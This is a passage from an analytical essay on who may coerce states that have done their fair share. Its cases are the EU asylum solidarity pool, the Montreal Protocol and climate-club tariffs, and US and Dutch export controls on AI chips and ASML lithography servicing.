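Strictly, only the share of Hungary and Slovakia was slack. If the other sixteen states had covered it in proportion to their own shares, each would have done a little over 4 per cent more. Germany's pledge of 4,555 relocations, or their equivalent, would have risen by about 200. But the excused states held more than a third of the total. Even if all sixteen had done their full share, the pool would have reached only about 61 per cent of its target, and the ordinary rules required nobody to fill the rest.

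Far fewer people moved than these figures suggest. Euronews' *EU-Migrationspakt bringt 2026 nur 1.283 Asylverlegungen* (2026) puts the total for the year at 1,283, and Fakti.bg's *Cyprus to relocate over 1,200 asylum seekers within the EU* reports that 715 had moved so far, all from Cyprus. States that had pledged relocations could instead count asylum seekers already on their territory. Germany did so, arguing that it had cared for many people who were other countries' responsibility, as dpa-AFX's *Flüchtlinge in EU* reports. That argument has some force, but Italy had refused most requests to take people back until the autumn of 2026, so it may have gained little from a promise not to send them there.

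Under these rules the claim belongs to states. Cyprus can ask for relocations, and if a contributing state doesn't carry out those it pledged, Cyprus can require it to take over the same number of cases instead. An asylum seeker may mention family or cultural ties to a country but has no right to choose it. A state under pressure can also lose its claim, because contributors need not honour their pledges if the European Commission finds systemic shortcomings in how that state applies the rules on responsibility for asylum cases. In July the Commission judged Cyprus's and Spain's cooperation adequate but wanted more from Italy, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's new migration rules face mixed progress as Italy lags behind transfers*. If Italy lost its claim, asylum seekers there would bear some of the consequences of its government's failure.

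The members' consent is also indirect, because ministers set the pool by qualified majority. Latvia complained, in a statement published by the Council of the EU, that the assessment of countries' situations gave too little weight to its location and hostile neighbours. It asked for a full deduction but still pledged €1.36 million, its whole share. By joining the EU, Latvia accepted that it would sometimes lose votes, and that is probably enough to give the others a claim. TASR's *Ministri EÚ sa dohodli na fonde solidarity, SR sľúbila pomoc 5,9 mil* reports that Slovakia disputes both the calculation of shares and whether the legal conditions for contributing to the pool for 2027 have been met. If Slovakia were right about the legal conditions, its consent to the voting rules would not oblige it to pay.

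Majority voting also lets governments reduce the burden before they divide it. The Commission proposed 35,000 relocations and €700 million for 2027, according to RTVE's *La UE acuerda la reubicación dentro del territorio comunitario de 30.000 migrantes* (2026), but ministers settled on the legal minimums. Every government could do its full share, and frontline countries would still get less help than the Commission thought they needed.

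Hungary and Slovakia's pledges for 2027 are roughly equal to their full shares, though 444's *Közel tízmillió euró értékű segítséget ajánlott fel Magyarország az EU migrációs alapjába* (2026) notes that Hungary's may involve no payment and still doesn't include taking in asylum seekers. Neither pledge makes up for the countries' refusal in 2026, which the Commission had not yet penalised when Antena 3's *Câți migranți a primit România prin Pactul Uniunii Europene pentru migrație* appeared. The Commission can still take them to court. But the rule that lets Cyprus make a claim over unfulfilled relocations covers only those a state has pledged, so a state that pledges 100 relocations and carries out 60 is worse off under it than one that pledges none.

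## Who may coerce a compliant state

The EU's asylum rules specify in advance who may enforce a relocation pledge, but few shared burdens have such rules. Without them, even when a state clearly ought to do more, it may be unclear whether any particular government is entitled to make it do so.

Families have similar arguments. Suppose two brothers agree to split the cost of heating their mother's house. The elder pays his half, the younger pays nothing, and by January the house is cold. Perhaps the elder ought to pay the rest. Their aunt could reasonably tell him so, and even threaten to stop lending him her car. If the younger brother made the same threat, the elder could fairly reply that the younger could pay the money himself.

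### Hoesch's rule

Hoesch thinks that dividing the earth into territories creates duties of justice towards refugees, because the earth originally belonged to everyone in common. His moderate view lets a state that has done its share try to stop more refugees from arriving. According to Stemplowska, it also holds that nobody may coerce others to do more than they themselves do.

In Owen's example of five states, A shelters twice its fair share of refugees, E shelters exactly its share, and the other three shelter less. Under this rule, A may pressure any of the others, and E may pressure the three shirkers, but the shirkers may not make E take any extra refugees. It is less clear what one shirker may do to another that does even less. Stemplowska takes the rule to require that the coercing state has done its fair share, or perhaps only that it has done more than the state it wants to coerce.

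Hoesch describes A's pressure on E as self-defence against an unfairly heavy burden. On Owen's reconstruction, the pressure may be legitimate if A cannot get the three shirking states to do their share and they face harsher sanctions than E does. But E has no duty to take refugees from A, so E may resist even if A's pressure is legitimate.

This is an odd kind of self-defence, since E has not attacked anybody. The two states are more like rival bidders for a house, who may each try to win without wronging the other, and the stronger bidder usually wins. A state next to a collapsing country is seldom the stronger one. Owen argues that past and present injustices, and not just bad luck, help determine which countries produce refugees and which ones border them. He also thinks the moderate view gives A a reason to help people smugglers, because E has to protect any refugees A can get past E's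 border controls.

The same rule explains why Hoesch doubts that international institutions, made up largely of "selfish states", may force E to relieve A. Owen replies that E still has a duty of justice to help. On that view, E is in the same position as the elder brother. It owes more help, and A may complain if it refuses, but the governments that shirked have no right to force it to provide that help.

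Stemplowska points out that if, as the objection holds, a body in which most members shirk has no right to coerce anyone, it cannot make the shirkers do their fair shares either. A defender of the rule could reply that a state which votes for a binding rule also binds itself. Suppose that 120 of 190 states have done less than their share, and an assembly of all 190 votes to fine every state for each place it fails to provide. The 120 are demanding no more of anyone than they will now have to do themselves, but they would be demanding more if they voted to make the other 70 cover the shortfall.

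It therefore matters how a body reaches its decisions. Stemplowska concedes this in a footnote that mentions an organisation's procedures and whether shirkers influence the outcome. A court that applies a formula written before anyone knew who would shirk is not acting for the shirkers just because they are members. The EU's asylum pool also looks better than a world of selfish states, since the two governments that pledged nothing for 2026 cannot win a vote among 27 by themselves.

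### Fair and Slacker

Stemplowska thinks a government may sometimes coerce another even when it has no right to. In her example, a state called Fair has done its fair share of hosting refugees, while a state called Slacker has done little or nothing. She sets aside the easier cases, in which Slacker has destroyed its own capacity to help or Fair could force Slacker to act. The remaining refugees can now reach safety only if Slacker takes them in or forces Fair to do so.

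Slacker cannot claim that it needs to coerce Fair, because it could protect the refugees itself. It therefore has no right to coerce Fair, and wrongs Fair by doing so. Fair has no duty to Slacker to give in. But Fair owes the refugees protection if Slacker will not provide it, and resistance would leave them in danger. Stemplowska concludes that Fair must not resist, and that Slacker has a conditional permission to coerce Fair on the refugees' behalf, which applies if Slacker will not help them itself.

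Fair has a right against this coercion even though it is not permitted to defend that right. Stemplowska shows how both can be true by comparing Fair to someone whose car a thief is about to drive away. If the owner could stop the thief only by killing him or by shooting a bystander in the leg, she would have to let the car go, but the thief would still have wronged her.

Fair still has two separate claims to compensation from Slacker, one for having to do Slacker's work and one for being coerced by Slacker. Suppose Slacker blocks Fair's exports until Fair takes in 10,000 people whom Slacker should have sheltered. If each person costs €20,000, Slacker owes Fair €200 million for the work. If the blockade cost Fair's exporters another €50 million, Slacker owes that too. An enforcer that had done its own share would presumably owe nothing for the coercion, since Stemplowska thinks the duty itself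 is enforceable. But Valentini thinks anyone who forces a complier to do more owes it an apology.

The conditional permission is the weakest part of the argument. Slacker meets the condition by refusing to help, so it can give itself the permission whenever it likes. A man at the pond who does not want to get wet might threaten a tired swimmer until she goes back for another child. This is better than walking away and letting the child drown. But he could have gone in himself, so it seems wrong to say he may threaten her. Perhaps Stemplowska has shown only that coercing Fair is less bad than abandoning the refugees. That would still explain why Fair should not resist, but Slacker could not cite a permission in its defence if other states penalised it for the coercion.

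Fair's duty not to resist is also limited. Fair owes this duty to the refugees, so it rules out only resistance that would leave them worse off. Fair could take in the 10,000 people and then sue Slacker, or stop cooperating with it on other matters until it pays. The example stipulates that Slacker will never help, but a real government could not be sure of that, and Slacker has good reason to bluff. If a month's resistance would probably make Slacker open its own reception centres, and the refugees can wait safely for a month, it is not obvious that Fair must give in at once.

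### Who should face penalties first, and how large

If somebody can make Slacker do its share, there is little reason to force Fair to do more. Owen would therefore coerce the shirking states first, provided that this does not leave refugees with less protection.

This order also matters in practice because Fair is easier to coerce than Slacker. A government that takes its duties seriously will probably give in sooner than one that has spent years avoiding them, so an enforcer who wants quick results may target the states that did their part. Reformers have tended not to do this. Hoesch notes that past attempts to improve refugee institutions aimed to bring in states that were doing too little, not to even out burdens among states that had already done their share.

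Refugees who need shelter this winter cannot wait for a case like the EU's against Hungary to finish, but an authority can put shirkers first without making them wait. It could require Fair to take the refugees in now and pursue Slacker for the cost, though Fair would have good reason to object if the authority then failed to pursue Slacker.

Owen's further condition is that compliers who refuse the extra work should face proportionally lower penalties than shirkers. Stemplowska doubts this, partly because penalties usually depend on more than how bad an offence is. Legislators also raise them when offenders are hard to catch, or so rich that a small fine would not deter them. If Fair is much richer than the shirkers, it may take a larger fine than theirs to get it to do the extra work.

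She also imagines ten states that each leave 10,000 people in danger, and a compliant state that could still take in all 100,000. She thinks it could be reasonable to use milder measures against the ten than against the compliant state, because its task is more urgent. But her example does not refute Owen's condition if "proportionally" means per person. Suppose each of the ten pays €30,000 for every person it leaves in danger, and the compliant state pays €25,000. Each of the ten would owe €300 million and the compliant state €2.5 billion, although its rate is lower. A more serious objection is that it may be unreasonable to ask one state to do the work that ten others left undone on top of its own.

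An enforcer cannot choose these rates freely. If sheltering a person costs €20,000, a state that considers only the money will pay a €15,000 fine instead. The compliant state's rate therefore has to exceed €20,000, and Owen's condition requires the shirkers' rate to be higher still. The shirkers' rate will not change their conduct, because the condition applies only where penalties have failed to do that, but it can still raise money. If the enforcer passes €20,000 per person on to the compliant state, that state does the extra work without paying for it. If the enforcer cannot collect from the shirkers, their higher rate does not help Fair.

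### Reaching states outside the regime

Members of a regime usually have no court that can fine an outsider and no budget from which to deduct a fine, but they can refuse to trade with it. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, restricts trade with non-parties. The current text of *Article 4*, published by the United Nations Environment Programme, requires each party to ban imports of an initial group of chemicals from non-parties starting in 1990, and exports to them starting in 1993.

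Later additions cover more chemicals, and bans also apply to listed products that contain some of them. Parties must discourage exports to non-parties of technology for making and using most of the chemicals, and they may not give new subsidies or insurance for exports that would help a non-party produce them. Neither restriction covers equipment for recycling the chemicals or developing substitutes.

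A non-party is exempt from the trade bans if a meeting of the parties finds that it fully complies with the controls and has submitted data showing this. UNEP's *Decision IV/17C* lists a separate decision on applying this exemption to Colombia. Conversely, a state that has joined the treaty but not accepted the controls on a particular chemical counts as a non-party for that chemical.

For climate policy, the economist William Nordhaus has proposed much broader pressure. In *Climate Clubs* (2015), he modelled a club whose members maintain a minimum price on each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit and put a uniform percentage tariff on all imports from non-members. The model divides the world into 15 regions, which join or stay out according to their own economic interest. Nordhaus tested minimum prices of $12.5, $25, $50 and $100 a tonne, with tariffs from zero to 10 per cent.

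Without a tariff, no region joined at any target carbon price. At the two lowest prices, a tariff of 2 or 3 per cent was enough for full participation. At $50, a 5 per cent tariff secured more than 90 per cent of the possible gains, but at $100 even a 10 per cent tariff left some regions outside. Raising the price from $25 to $100 makes the emissions cuts four times as large. If costs rise with the square of the cut, as in the simplest version of the model, the cuts then cost sixteen times as much, while the tariff hurts an outsider no more than before. With mid-range tariffs, so few regions joined at a target of $100 that the average carbon price was lower than with a target of $50.

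Nordhaus illustrates the incentive with the United States, assuming that the target price is $25 and the other high-income countries have joined. The table shows the net effect on the United States in billions of dollars a year.

| | United States joins | United States stays out |
|---|---|---|
| No tariff | −1.2 | 7.0 |
| 4 per cent tariff | 35.5 | −8.6 |

Without the tariff, the United States is $8.2 billion better off staying out, but with the tariff it is $44.1 billion better off joining. Only $15.6 billion of this $52.3 billion swing comes from avoiding other countries' tariffs. The other $36.7 billion comes from the United States' own tariffs on countries still outside, so in this example the club works more by reward than by threat, with those countries paying for much of the reward.

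Members could instead tax only the carbon content of their imports. This would be easier to defend, because a foreign steelmaker would pay the same charge as a domestic one, but it would achieve much less. Nordhaus points out that the United States exports less than 1 per cent of the electricity it generates, so a border tax would barely affect emissions from its coal-fired power stations. *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?* (Farrokhi and Lashkaripour, 2025) calculates that adding the best possible carbon border taxes to existing tariffs would deliver only 3.4 per cent of what optimal carbon pricing worldwide could. *Climate Clubs and Carbon Border Adjustments*, which summarises their results, reports that club-style penalties can cut emissions much further.

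### Whether an outsider has a complaint

An outsider may object that it never agreed to the members' rules. Whether the members wrong an outsider seems to depend on what they withhold and on what the outsider already owes. Under the Montreal Protocol, members mainly refuse to trade with outsiders in the harmful chemicals and products that contain them. An outsider seems to have no right to that trade unless the members have promised it.

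A tariff on everything an outsider exports is harder to justify, because many countries have promised one another low tariffs. Nordhaus would amend international trade law to allow such tariffs and forbid retaliation, and his results assume that outsiders do not retaliate. But the amendments would presumably also need the consent of the countries most likely to stay outside the club.

The United States once restricted imports of shrimp from countries that did not require fishing boats to use devices that let sea turtles escape. According to *Of False Conflicts and Real Challenges*, a World Trade Organization panel reasoned that making market access depend on the exporting country's policies would threaten the trading system. The organisation's Appellate Body rejected that reasoning in 1998 but found that the United States had discriminated between countries in applying the measure.

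The lack of consent matters less if the outsider is harming other people. Even Mill, who was cautious about forcing people to help, thought that society should normally make them answer for harm. Nordhaus estimates that by staying out, the United States would emit about 800 million more tonnes a year and cause $16 billion of damage abroad. If every other region had joined, a 2 per cent tariff would cost the United States $10 billion. Across all 15 regions, the damage totals $124 billion and the penalties $102 billion, which is roughly in line, though the match is poorer for individual regions. A tariff on a country that refuses to shelter refugees would need a different justification, because such a country has usually failed to help rather than done harm.

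An outsider can also accept that it owes something but object that the club demands too much. Every member must meet the same carbon price, whatever its income or past emissions. South Africa, whose economy is carbon-intensive, joined in only 45 per cent of the versions with a tariff, compared with 88 per cent for Canada. It often ended up worse off than with no club. Nordhaus suggests exempting poor countries until they reach middle incomes, but this would not help South Africa. He acknowledges that treating all countries alike raises questions of justice. Andre and Pirlot (2024), in *When Are Carbon Border Adjustment Measures Just*, report a related complaint that rich countries use border taxes to protect their own industries at the expense of poorer countries.

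Nordhaus has a partial answer. In his model, every region would prefer a club with penalties and a modest carbon price to no club. Even regions that stay out would gain more from the members' emissions cuts than they would lose through the tariffs. A modest club therefore need not make anyone poorer, but a country can benefit from an arrangement and still bear too much of its cost.

An outsider that has done its fair share without joining has the strongest complaint. The Montreal exemption protects such a state if it observes all the controls. The climate club might not, because its tariff applies in full to any country below the target. If the target is $25, a country with a carbon price of $24 pays the same tariff as one with almost no carbon price. A poor country with a price of $10 also pays the full tariff, even if that price is its fair share given its capacity. Nordhaus admits that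 this departs from proportionality, but thinks the all-or-nothing choice is central to getting countries to join.

Enforcement can create extra work for compliant states. In the climate model, small tariffs benefit the countries that levy them, so nobody has to force members to take part. Nordhaus contrasts these tariffs with European sanctions on Russian energy companies, which would probably raise energy prices in Europe. When a sanction is costly, a state that has already done its share may ask who is entitled to make it join in. The parties to the Montreal Protocol can reply that each promised to ban the trade. Without such a promise, the other members need a separate argument that the state owes this work, and under Hoesch's rule they may not force it to bear more of the cost than they bear themselves.

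## Chip export controls with gaps in membership

No treaty obliges the countries that make AI chips, or the machines for producing them, to withhold either from China. Licensing rules differ from one supplier country to another. The US Congress is close to passing a bill that would press other suppliers to match US rules. The Dutch government is trying to block the bill because the Netherlands is home to ASML, whose lithography machines print circuit patterns onto silicon.

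### The rules in December 2026

Exporters need a licence to ship advanced AI chips from the United States to China, and until January 2026 officials presumed they would refuse it. In December 2025 President Trump announced that companies could sell China Nvidia's H200 and similar chips in exchange for a 25 per cent fee to the US government, JD Supra reports. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security put the policy into effect with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The bureau now reviews applications case by case for chips up to about the level of the H200. An exporter must show that the sale will not delay any American customer's order, and may ship to China at most half as many chips of that type as it ships to customers in the United States. The bureau still presumes refusal for stronger chips and for re-exports from other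 countries.

Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Nvidia has since stopped selling licensed H200s, though it made $2.4 billion from selling weaker chips to the region in the three months to October.

Chinese companies can use advanced chips without importing them by renting time on computers abroad. The bureau tightened its rules in November to address this. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes a new licence requirement for chips bound for data centres anywhere that give companies based in China, or in certain other countries, more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is 12 million on the US government's index of chip performance, which would take about 570 of the strongest chips covered by the January rule, each scoring just under 21,000. Advanced chips bound for Indonesia,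 Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now need a licence too. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) attributes this second requirement to the risk of diversion, in which chips sold to one buyer end up with another who could not have got a licence.

The Netherlands has required licences for some chipmaking machines since September 2023. In 2024, the government extended the requirement to more deep ultraviolet lithography machines (Government of the Netherlands, *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment*, 2024). Since April 2025, exporters have also needed licences for certain measuring and inspection tools (Government of the Netherlands, *Export controls on advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment to be tightened*, 2025). The Dutch rules apply to every destination outside the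 EU. Officials decide each case separately, and the government says this is not an export ban. Japan has required licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment since July 2023.

ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* reports that both countries still let their companies service machines in Chinese plants, including machines they could no longer sell there. American toolmakers are not allowed to do this at plants that make advanced chips. The gap may be smaller than it looks. *New Momentum, Old Problems*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says both governments have taken steps, often discreetly, to limit servicing as well as sales.

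American rules also apply to some goods that no American company made. Under the *foreign direct product rule*, the United States claims control over certain foreign goods if they are the direct product of American technology or software, or if they come from a plant whose main equipment is such a product. It also claims control over some foreign goods because they contain American parts.

The bill before Congress, the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, would extend this reach. It would require the US government to negotiate matching controls with every friendly country that makes key equipment, and to impose American controls on those countries' exports if the talks fail. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026) allows 240 days for the talks, with one extension of up to 60. The Senate version allows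 150 days and up to 90 more, according to Zhang's (2026) *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*. Congressional leaders have agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century, but neither bill is law yet.

Eastland reports that negotiators softened the bill's terms on servicing. The bill would previously have barred companies like ASML from maintaining restricted machines, and it now requires them to get American permission. But the earlier Senate text published by the U.S. Congress already required a licence, "with a policy of denying such license". The change therefore eases the terms only if officials no longer have to deny licences by default.

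### Who belongs to the regime

The chip export controls are aimed at China. The MATCH Act groups it with Russia, Iran and North Korea as countries of concern, whereas Dutch export rules are formally neutral between countries, as the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, explains in replies to a member of parliament (Hoogeveen and Sjoerdsma (2026), in *Vragen van het lid Hoogeveen*).

The United States, the Netherlands and Japan are members in a loose sense, since each restricts some exports and knows that the others do too. None of them is clearly a defaulter, because a state can default only on a duty it has accepted. The Dutch government accepts that the uncontrolled export of advanced chip technology is dangerous. It takes part in the Wassenaar Arrangement, a forum in which states coordinate export controls, and in 2026 it joined Pax Silica, a US-led alliance on AI supply chains, as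 Tom's Hardware's *US secures Netherlands for Pax Silica alliance in key win* reports. But Sjoerdsma maintains that each country decides for itself which controls its security requires, so the Dutch government has hardly promised to copy another country's list.

The five countries whose chip imports now need an American licence look more like outsiders. Their data centres could supply China with computing power that the members withhold, and Washington has started policing their chip imports without waiting for them to join. South Korea and Germany also have companies that make chipmaking equipment. The House text would treat members and outsiders alike, because it covers any country that makes a key machine and is not itself a country of concern.

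It is harder to say whether the Netherlands has done its fair share. It has done what it undertook to do, but it falls short on servicing if the American list sets its share. Weighting shares by capacity doesn't settle the matter, because capacity here means the ability to withhold something that others cannot easily supply, and in lithography that would put most of the burden on one small country. American lawmakers present the demand as one for equal treatment, and the House text refers to a level playing field. That description has some merit, since American toolmakers have already given up this servicing work. But nobody agreed to the American list as a common standard, so it seems fairer to treat the Netherlands as a compliant state being asked to do more.

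### What a supplier state gives up

The most visible burden is lost sales. Zhang reports that ASML expects China to account for about 20 per cent of its net sales in 2026, down from 29.1 per cent in 2025. CSIS gives 27 per cent for 2025, and the member of parliament who questioned Sjoerdsma gave 33 per cent, possibly because they count different kinds of revenue. The drop doesn't measure what the controls cost, because a share can fall when sales elsewhere grow, and Chinese buyers may have stocked up early for fear of new rules. A total ban on business with China would directly cost ASML roughly 20 per cent of its sales at most, and a ban on servicing alone would cost less.

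The state decides on the export controls, but ASML's shareholders, workers and suppliers bear the financial cost. In the asylum pool, by contrast, governments pay from their own budgets. A government could spread the burden more fairly by compensating the company. The House text directs American officials to assess what "additional incentives" might persuade allies to adopt the controls, so Congress has at least considered payment.

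Policing takes less money but more staff. A licensing office has to find out who will use a machine and whether it stays where the exporter said it would. Under the November rule, American exporters are expected to keep records of how foreign data centres check their customers. Another bill in the defence package, the Chip Security Act, would require advanced chips sent abroad to carry some means of tracking their location or inventory. An ally may not have the inspectors to match these measures. CSIS notes that the EU has no counterpart to the American bureau, so each member state has to enforce its own controls. CSIS also notes that the bureau has lost many of its experienced negotiators.

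Retaliation is the least predictable burden. According to CSIS, American pressure contributed to the Dutch government's decision to take back control of Nexperia, a maker of basic chips. China retaliated, and the disruption shut down Honda factories as far away as Mexico. *Antwoord van minister Sjoerdsma* (2026) describes a Chinese decree that allows countermeasures against other countries' extraterritorial laws. Under the decree, China plans to list foreign organisations and individuals that help carry out such laws.

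Yet Sjoerdsma told parliament in November that his talks with Chinese ministers gave him no impression that Beijing would retaliate against the Netherlands if the MATCH Act passed. According to Metro's *Kabinet over Match Act* (2026), his reason is that China sees the matter as Washington's decision. If he is right, a country forced into a change may escape a punishment that it would suffer for making the same change by choice. A government in that position might privately prefer to be forced. ASML might not share that preference, because it could still end up on the Chinese list.

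### Backfilling

The effect of these burdens depends on backfilling, in which other suppliers replace the goods a state withholds. If they replace a fraction *b*, the net effect is 1 − *b* of what the state withholds, and the burden per unit of effect is 1/(1 − *b*) times what it would be without backfilling.

Suppose a country withholds 100 machines, and each lost sale costs it €50 million, or €5 billion in all.

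| Fraction replaced (*b*) | Machines denied, net | Cost per machine denied |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | €50 million |
| 0.4 | 60 | €83 million |
| 0.9 | 10 | €500 million |

The multiplier resembles the one for a shared burden, where each performing state does 1/*p* times its share, but the consequence differs. A state can make up for its neighbours by sheltering more refugees. When a supplier withholds more machines, however, other suppliers replace a fraction *b* of the extra ones too, and no supplier can withhold more than it sells. To deny the target 60 machines when *b* is 0.9, a country would have to withhold 600. A country that sells only 100 cannot do this, however willing it is.

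Only replacement that happens because of the control counts towards *b*. If Chinese factories would have made 20 machines anyway, those 20 are not backfilling. This makes *b* hard to measure, since it depends on what would have happened without the control.

For the most advanced kinds of equipment, *b* currently seems low. CSIS estimates that China produces about 1 per cent of the lithography machines it needs. The best-known case is immersion lithography, which prints finer patterns by putting liquid between lens and silicon. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* reports that China has no domestic equivalent suitable for volume production. But Japan's Nikon also makes immersion machines. If the Netherlands stopped all sales and Japan did not, Nikon could supply some of the missing machines, so the value of Dutch restraint depends partly on what Japan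 decides. Buchanan's argument from assurance therefore favours an agreement that binds both countries over pressure on either alone.

The same machines also affect controls on finished chips. Tom's Hardware reports that SMIC, a Chinese chipmaker, widely uses machines from ASML and Nikon to produce its advanced 7-nanometre chips. China therefore still depends partly on foreign machines to replace foreign chips with its own, and a country that keeps selling those machines can raise *b* for the countries that withhold chips.

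The replacement rate for machines may not stay low. In December 2025 China began requiring chip plants to buy at least half of their equipment from domestic suppliers, though CSIS reports that foreign-owned plants have received one-year waivers because domestic machines are not yet available. ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, argues that tighter restrictions would help Chinese competitors develop faster. He has an interest in saying so, and the Chinese government wants its own machines whatever the Netherlands does, but a large guaranteed market does help a new supplier. The House version of the MATCH Act expires after five years. If *b* rose in even steps from 0.1 in the first year to 0.9 in the fifth, other suppliers would replace half of everything withheld over that time, and the cost per machine denied would average twice the original figure.

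CSIS uses the same facts to recommend the opposite policy, which is to sell China more so that it stays dependent and the seller keeps its influence. This policy also has a limit, because such influence is worth little unless the seller would be prepared to withhold the goods at some point.

### Whether the risks amount to dire need

Stemplowska's argument gives the most direct support for forcing compliant states to take on the burdens others leave, but it covers only people in dire need. When ASML sells a machine, nobody is yet in dire need because of the sale. The Dutch government says it is concerned that advanced chips can play a key role in advanced military applications, and according to the House text, AI is transforming military affairs and the balance of power. Some supporters of controls also worry about AI systems that their developers cannot control.

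The argument for counting these risks as dire need is that they differ from the dangers in ordinary rescues only in timing and probability. People killed in a war, or in a disaster involving an AI system, lose as much as people who drown. Governments do not wait for the first deaths before containing an epidemic. Suppose that a control costs €2 billion a year and reduces by one in ten thousand the annual chance of a catastrophe that would kill a million people. It would save an average of 100 lives a year at €20 million each, which is high but not absurd by the standards of safety regulation. If 90 per cent backfilling cut the reduction in risk to a tenth, the cost would be €200 million a life.

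Nobody has a reliable figure for the reduction in risk, which weakens this case. If it were one in a million instead of one in ten thousand, the control would save one life a year for €2 billion, even with no backfilling. Withholding a machine also prevents a death only if a plant would have used it to make advanced chips, somebody would have built a dangerous system with those chips, and the harm would not have happened without that machine. At the pond, by contrast, every adult can see that going in will save the child. Withholding chips from one country also does nothing to prevent accidents in the countries that keep them.

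Shortages could hurt people as well. China's two main memory-chip makers, CXMT and YMTC, depend heavily on ASML's equipment. According to CSIS, an abrupt cut-off would reduce their output during a global shortage, after memory prices had risen by roughly 90 per cent in the first quarter of 2026. More expensive computers should be counted as a harm, though they are not a humanitarian emergency.

A better argument starts from everyone's right not to be attacked, which a supplier may violate by knowingly equipping an attacker. On this view, if the Netherlands withheld a machine, it would be refusing to contribute to a harm rather than rescuing anyone, as Stemplowska's bystander does when she declines to hand somebody a glass of poisoned water. This duty is not limited to a fair share of the burden. Backfilling by other suppliers also weakens it less than it weakens a duty to help. A shopkeeper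 who sells a knife to a man he knows is about to commit murder is not excused because the man could have bought one next door.

The argument depends on what the supplier knows, though. Most chips from a large plant go into things that harm nobody, so selling the tools to make them is not like handing someone a weapon. The argument supports refusing buyers who have known military links and are likely to use the goods wrongfully. The Senate bill singles out SMIC, YMTC and Huawei for their part in developing advanced chips of use to the Chinese military, which is closer to this standard than a rule covering every buyer in the country. The Dutch government describes its approach as surgical, focused on preventing the spread of weapons and undesirable uses. Justifying a countrywide refusal would take evidence that officials cannot tell the dangerous buyers from the rest. That may well be true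 in some cases, especially where ownership is hard to trace.

Critics can also argue that the controls serve American advantage more than anyone's safety, and they can find plenty of support in the official texts. The House text calls protecting America's lead in semiconductors essential to national security. It also forbids American officials to extend the deadline for allies in a way that would harm American companies' technological lead over those allies' companies. The January rule cites the need to maintain "technological superiority", and several of its conditions protect American buyers from delays in getting chips, which a rule written only to prevent weapons development would have no obvious reason to do.

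But advantage and safety can overlap. Someone who trusts democratic governments more than the Chinese government to restrain military AI will think that an American or European lead makes the world safer. The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, accepts part of this view in Omroep Brabant's *Na Tweede Kamer stuurt ook kabinet een brief over exportbeperkingen ASML*, where he speaks of a shared interest in keeping companies like ASML within fairly liberal economies.

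If the lead is a shared benefit, the principle of fair play might give the Netherlands a duty to help maintain it. Klosko includes national defence among the benefits that can create such duties, but he also requires that burdens and benefits be distributed fairly. A scheme that protects one member's companies against another's is unlikely to meet that condition. Even if it did, the duty would be owed to partners and would have little of the urgency that makes a forced rescue acceptable.

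It therefore seems doubtful that the controls as a whole are a case of dire need. Narrower refusals to sell, aimed at buyers likely to do serious wrong, have a stronger basis in other people's rights.

### Servicing machines already sold

The demand that ASML stop maintaining its machines in Chinese plants is a good test because it covers machines that were legal to sell at the time. Chipmakers rely on that maintenance to limit interruptions and keep the machines working well.

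To justify enforcing this duty, the Americans must first show that the Netherlands has it. No agreement creates the duty, so it has to come from the danger the chips pose. If a plant is making chips for weapons that are likely to be used unjustly, repairing its machines contributes to that use, much as selling them would. Repair may even be a more direct contribution, since an engineer on site can see what the plant does. The duty is hard to establish for a plant that makes ordinary memory chips. The Dutch government would certainly refuse to impose a general ban if left alone, but it has tightened its own licensing twice since 2023, so a narrower request might succeed without any threat.

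People at risk from such weapons could be entitled to the restraint. American toolmakers have reason to resent competitors who may offer a service they cannot, but they have no such entitlement. The buyers have a claim against the restraint. A plant that paid for a machine and ten years of maintenance is like Valentini's customer who has paid for his meals. Hoogeveen, the member of parliament, asked whether a ban would amount to a forced breach of contract, and Sjoerdsma replied only that the consequences would depend on the detailed rules and any exceptions.

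A contract does not give anyone a right to help with wrongdoing, and governments often forbid companies to perform contracts that have become dangerous. But if the buyer has done nothing wrong, someone else ought to bear its loss. ASML is a poor candidate, since it sold the machine with its government's permission. On Valentini's account of justified force, the United States would owe something to the Dutch, and perhaps to the buyer, if it compelled the ban.

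The duty would be definite enough to enforce. The House text requires a licence for all servicing of any covered item at a listed plant, and the American government would have to publish the list. Zhang reports that the Senate version includes repairs, software updates and other technical services. An enforcer could usually tell whether ASML had sent an engineer. A phone call about a safety fault would be harder to classify, and a sensible rule would exempt repairs that prevent injury.

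The effect of stopping the work would depend on who could replace ASML's engineers. The plants have their own technicians, and local companies would try to copy spare parts. Suppose, using invented figures, that a withdrawal would at first reduce a group of plants' output by 30 per cent, and that ASML would lose €500 million in service fees. With no replacement, each percentage point of lost output would cost ASML about €17 million. If local engineers recovered two-fifths of the loss, the figure would be €28 million, and if they recovered nine-tenths, it would be €167 million. Local engineers would probably manage badly in the first months and better later, so a ban would be most effective early on. Licensing the work plant by plant would be milder, and could achieve nearly as much if only a few plants are dangerous.

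The cost to the Netherlands looks bearable if the ban covers a small number of plants. ASML would lose part of its Chinese revenue, and American companies have already accepted a similar loss. The cost would look much less bearable if China responded by restricting the materials it exports to Dutch manufacturers, and a minister's impression from his meetings is not enough to rule that out. Payment from the United States would help with ASML's lost revenue but could not fully insure the Netherlands against such restrictions.

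The United States may generally refuse to sell its own parts to a company whose conduct it dislikes. The House text goes much further. It lets American controls reach a foreign machine with any controlled American content, and it requires the Commerce Department to write to the heads of foreign companies about the penalties for disobeying. If ASML accepted a condition on servicing when it bought the American parts, the United States has a reasonable complaint if ASML breaks it. But ASML did not agree to a condition imposed after it sold the machine, so only the danger that the condition is meant to prevent can justify it.

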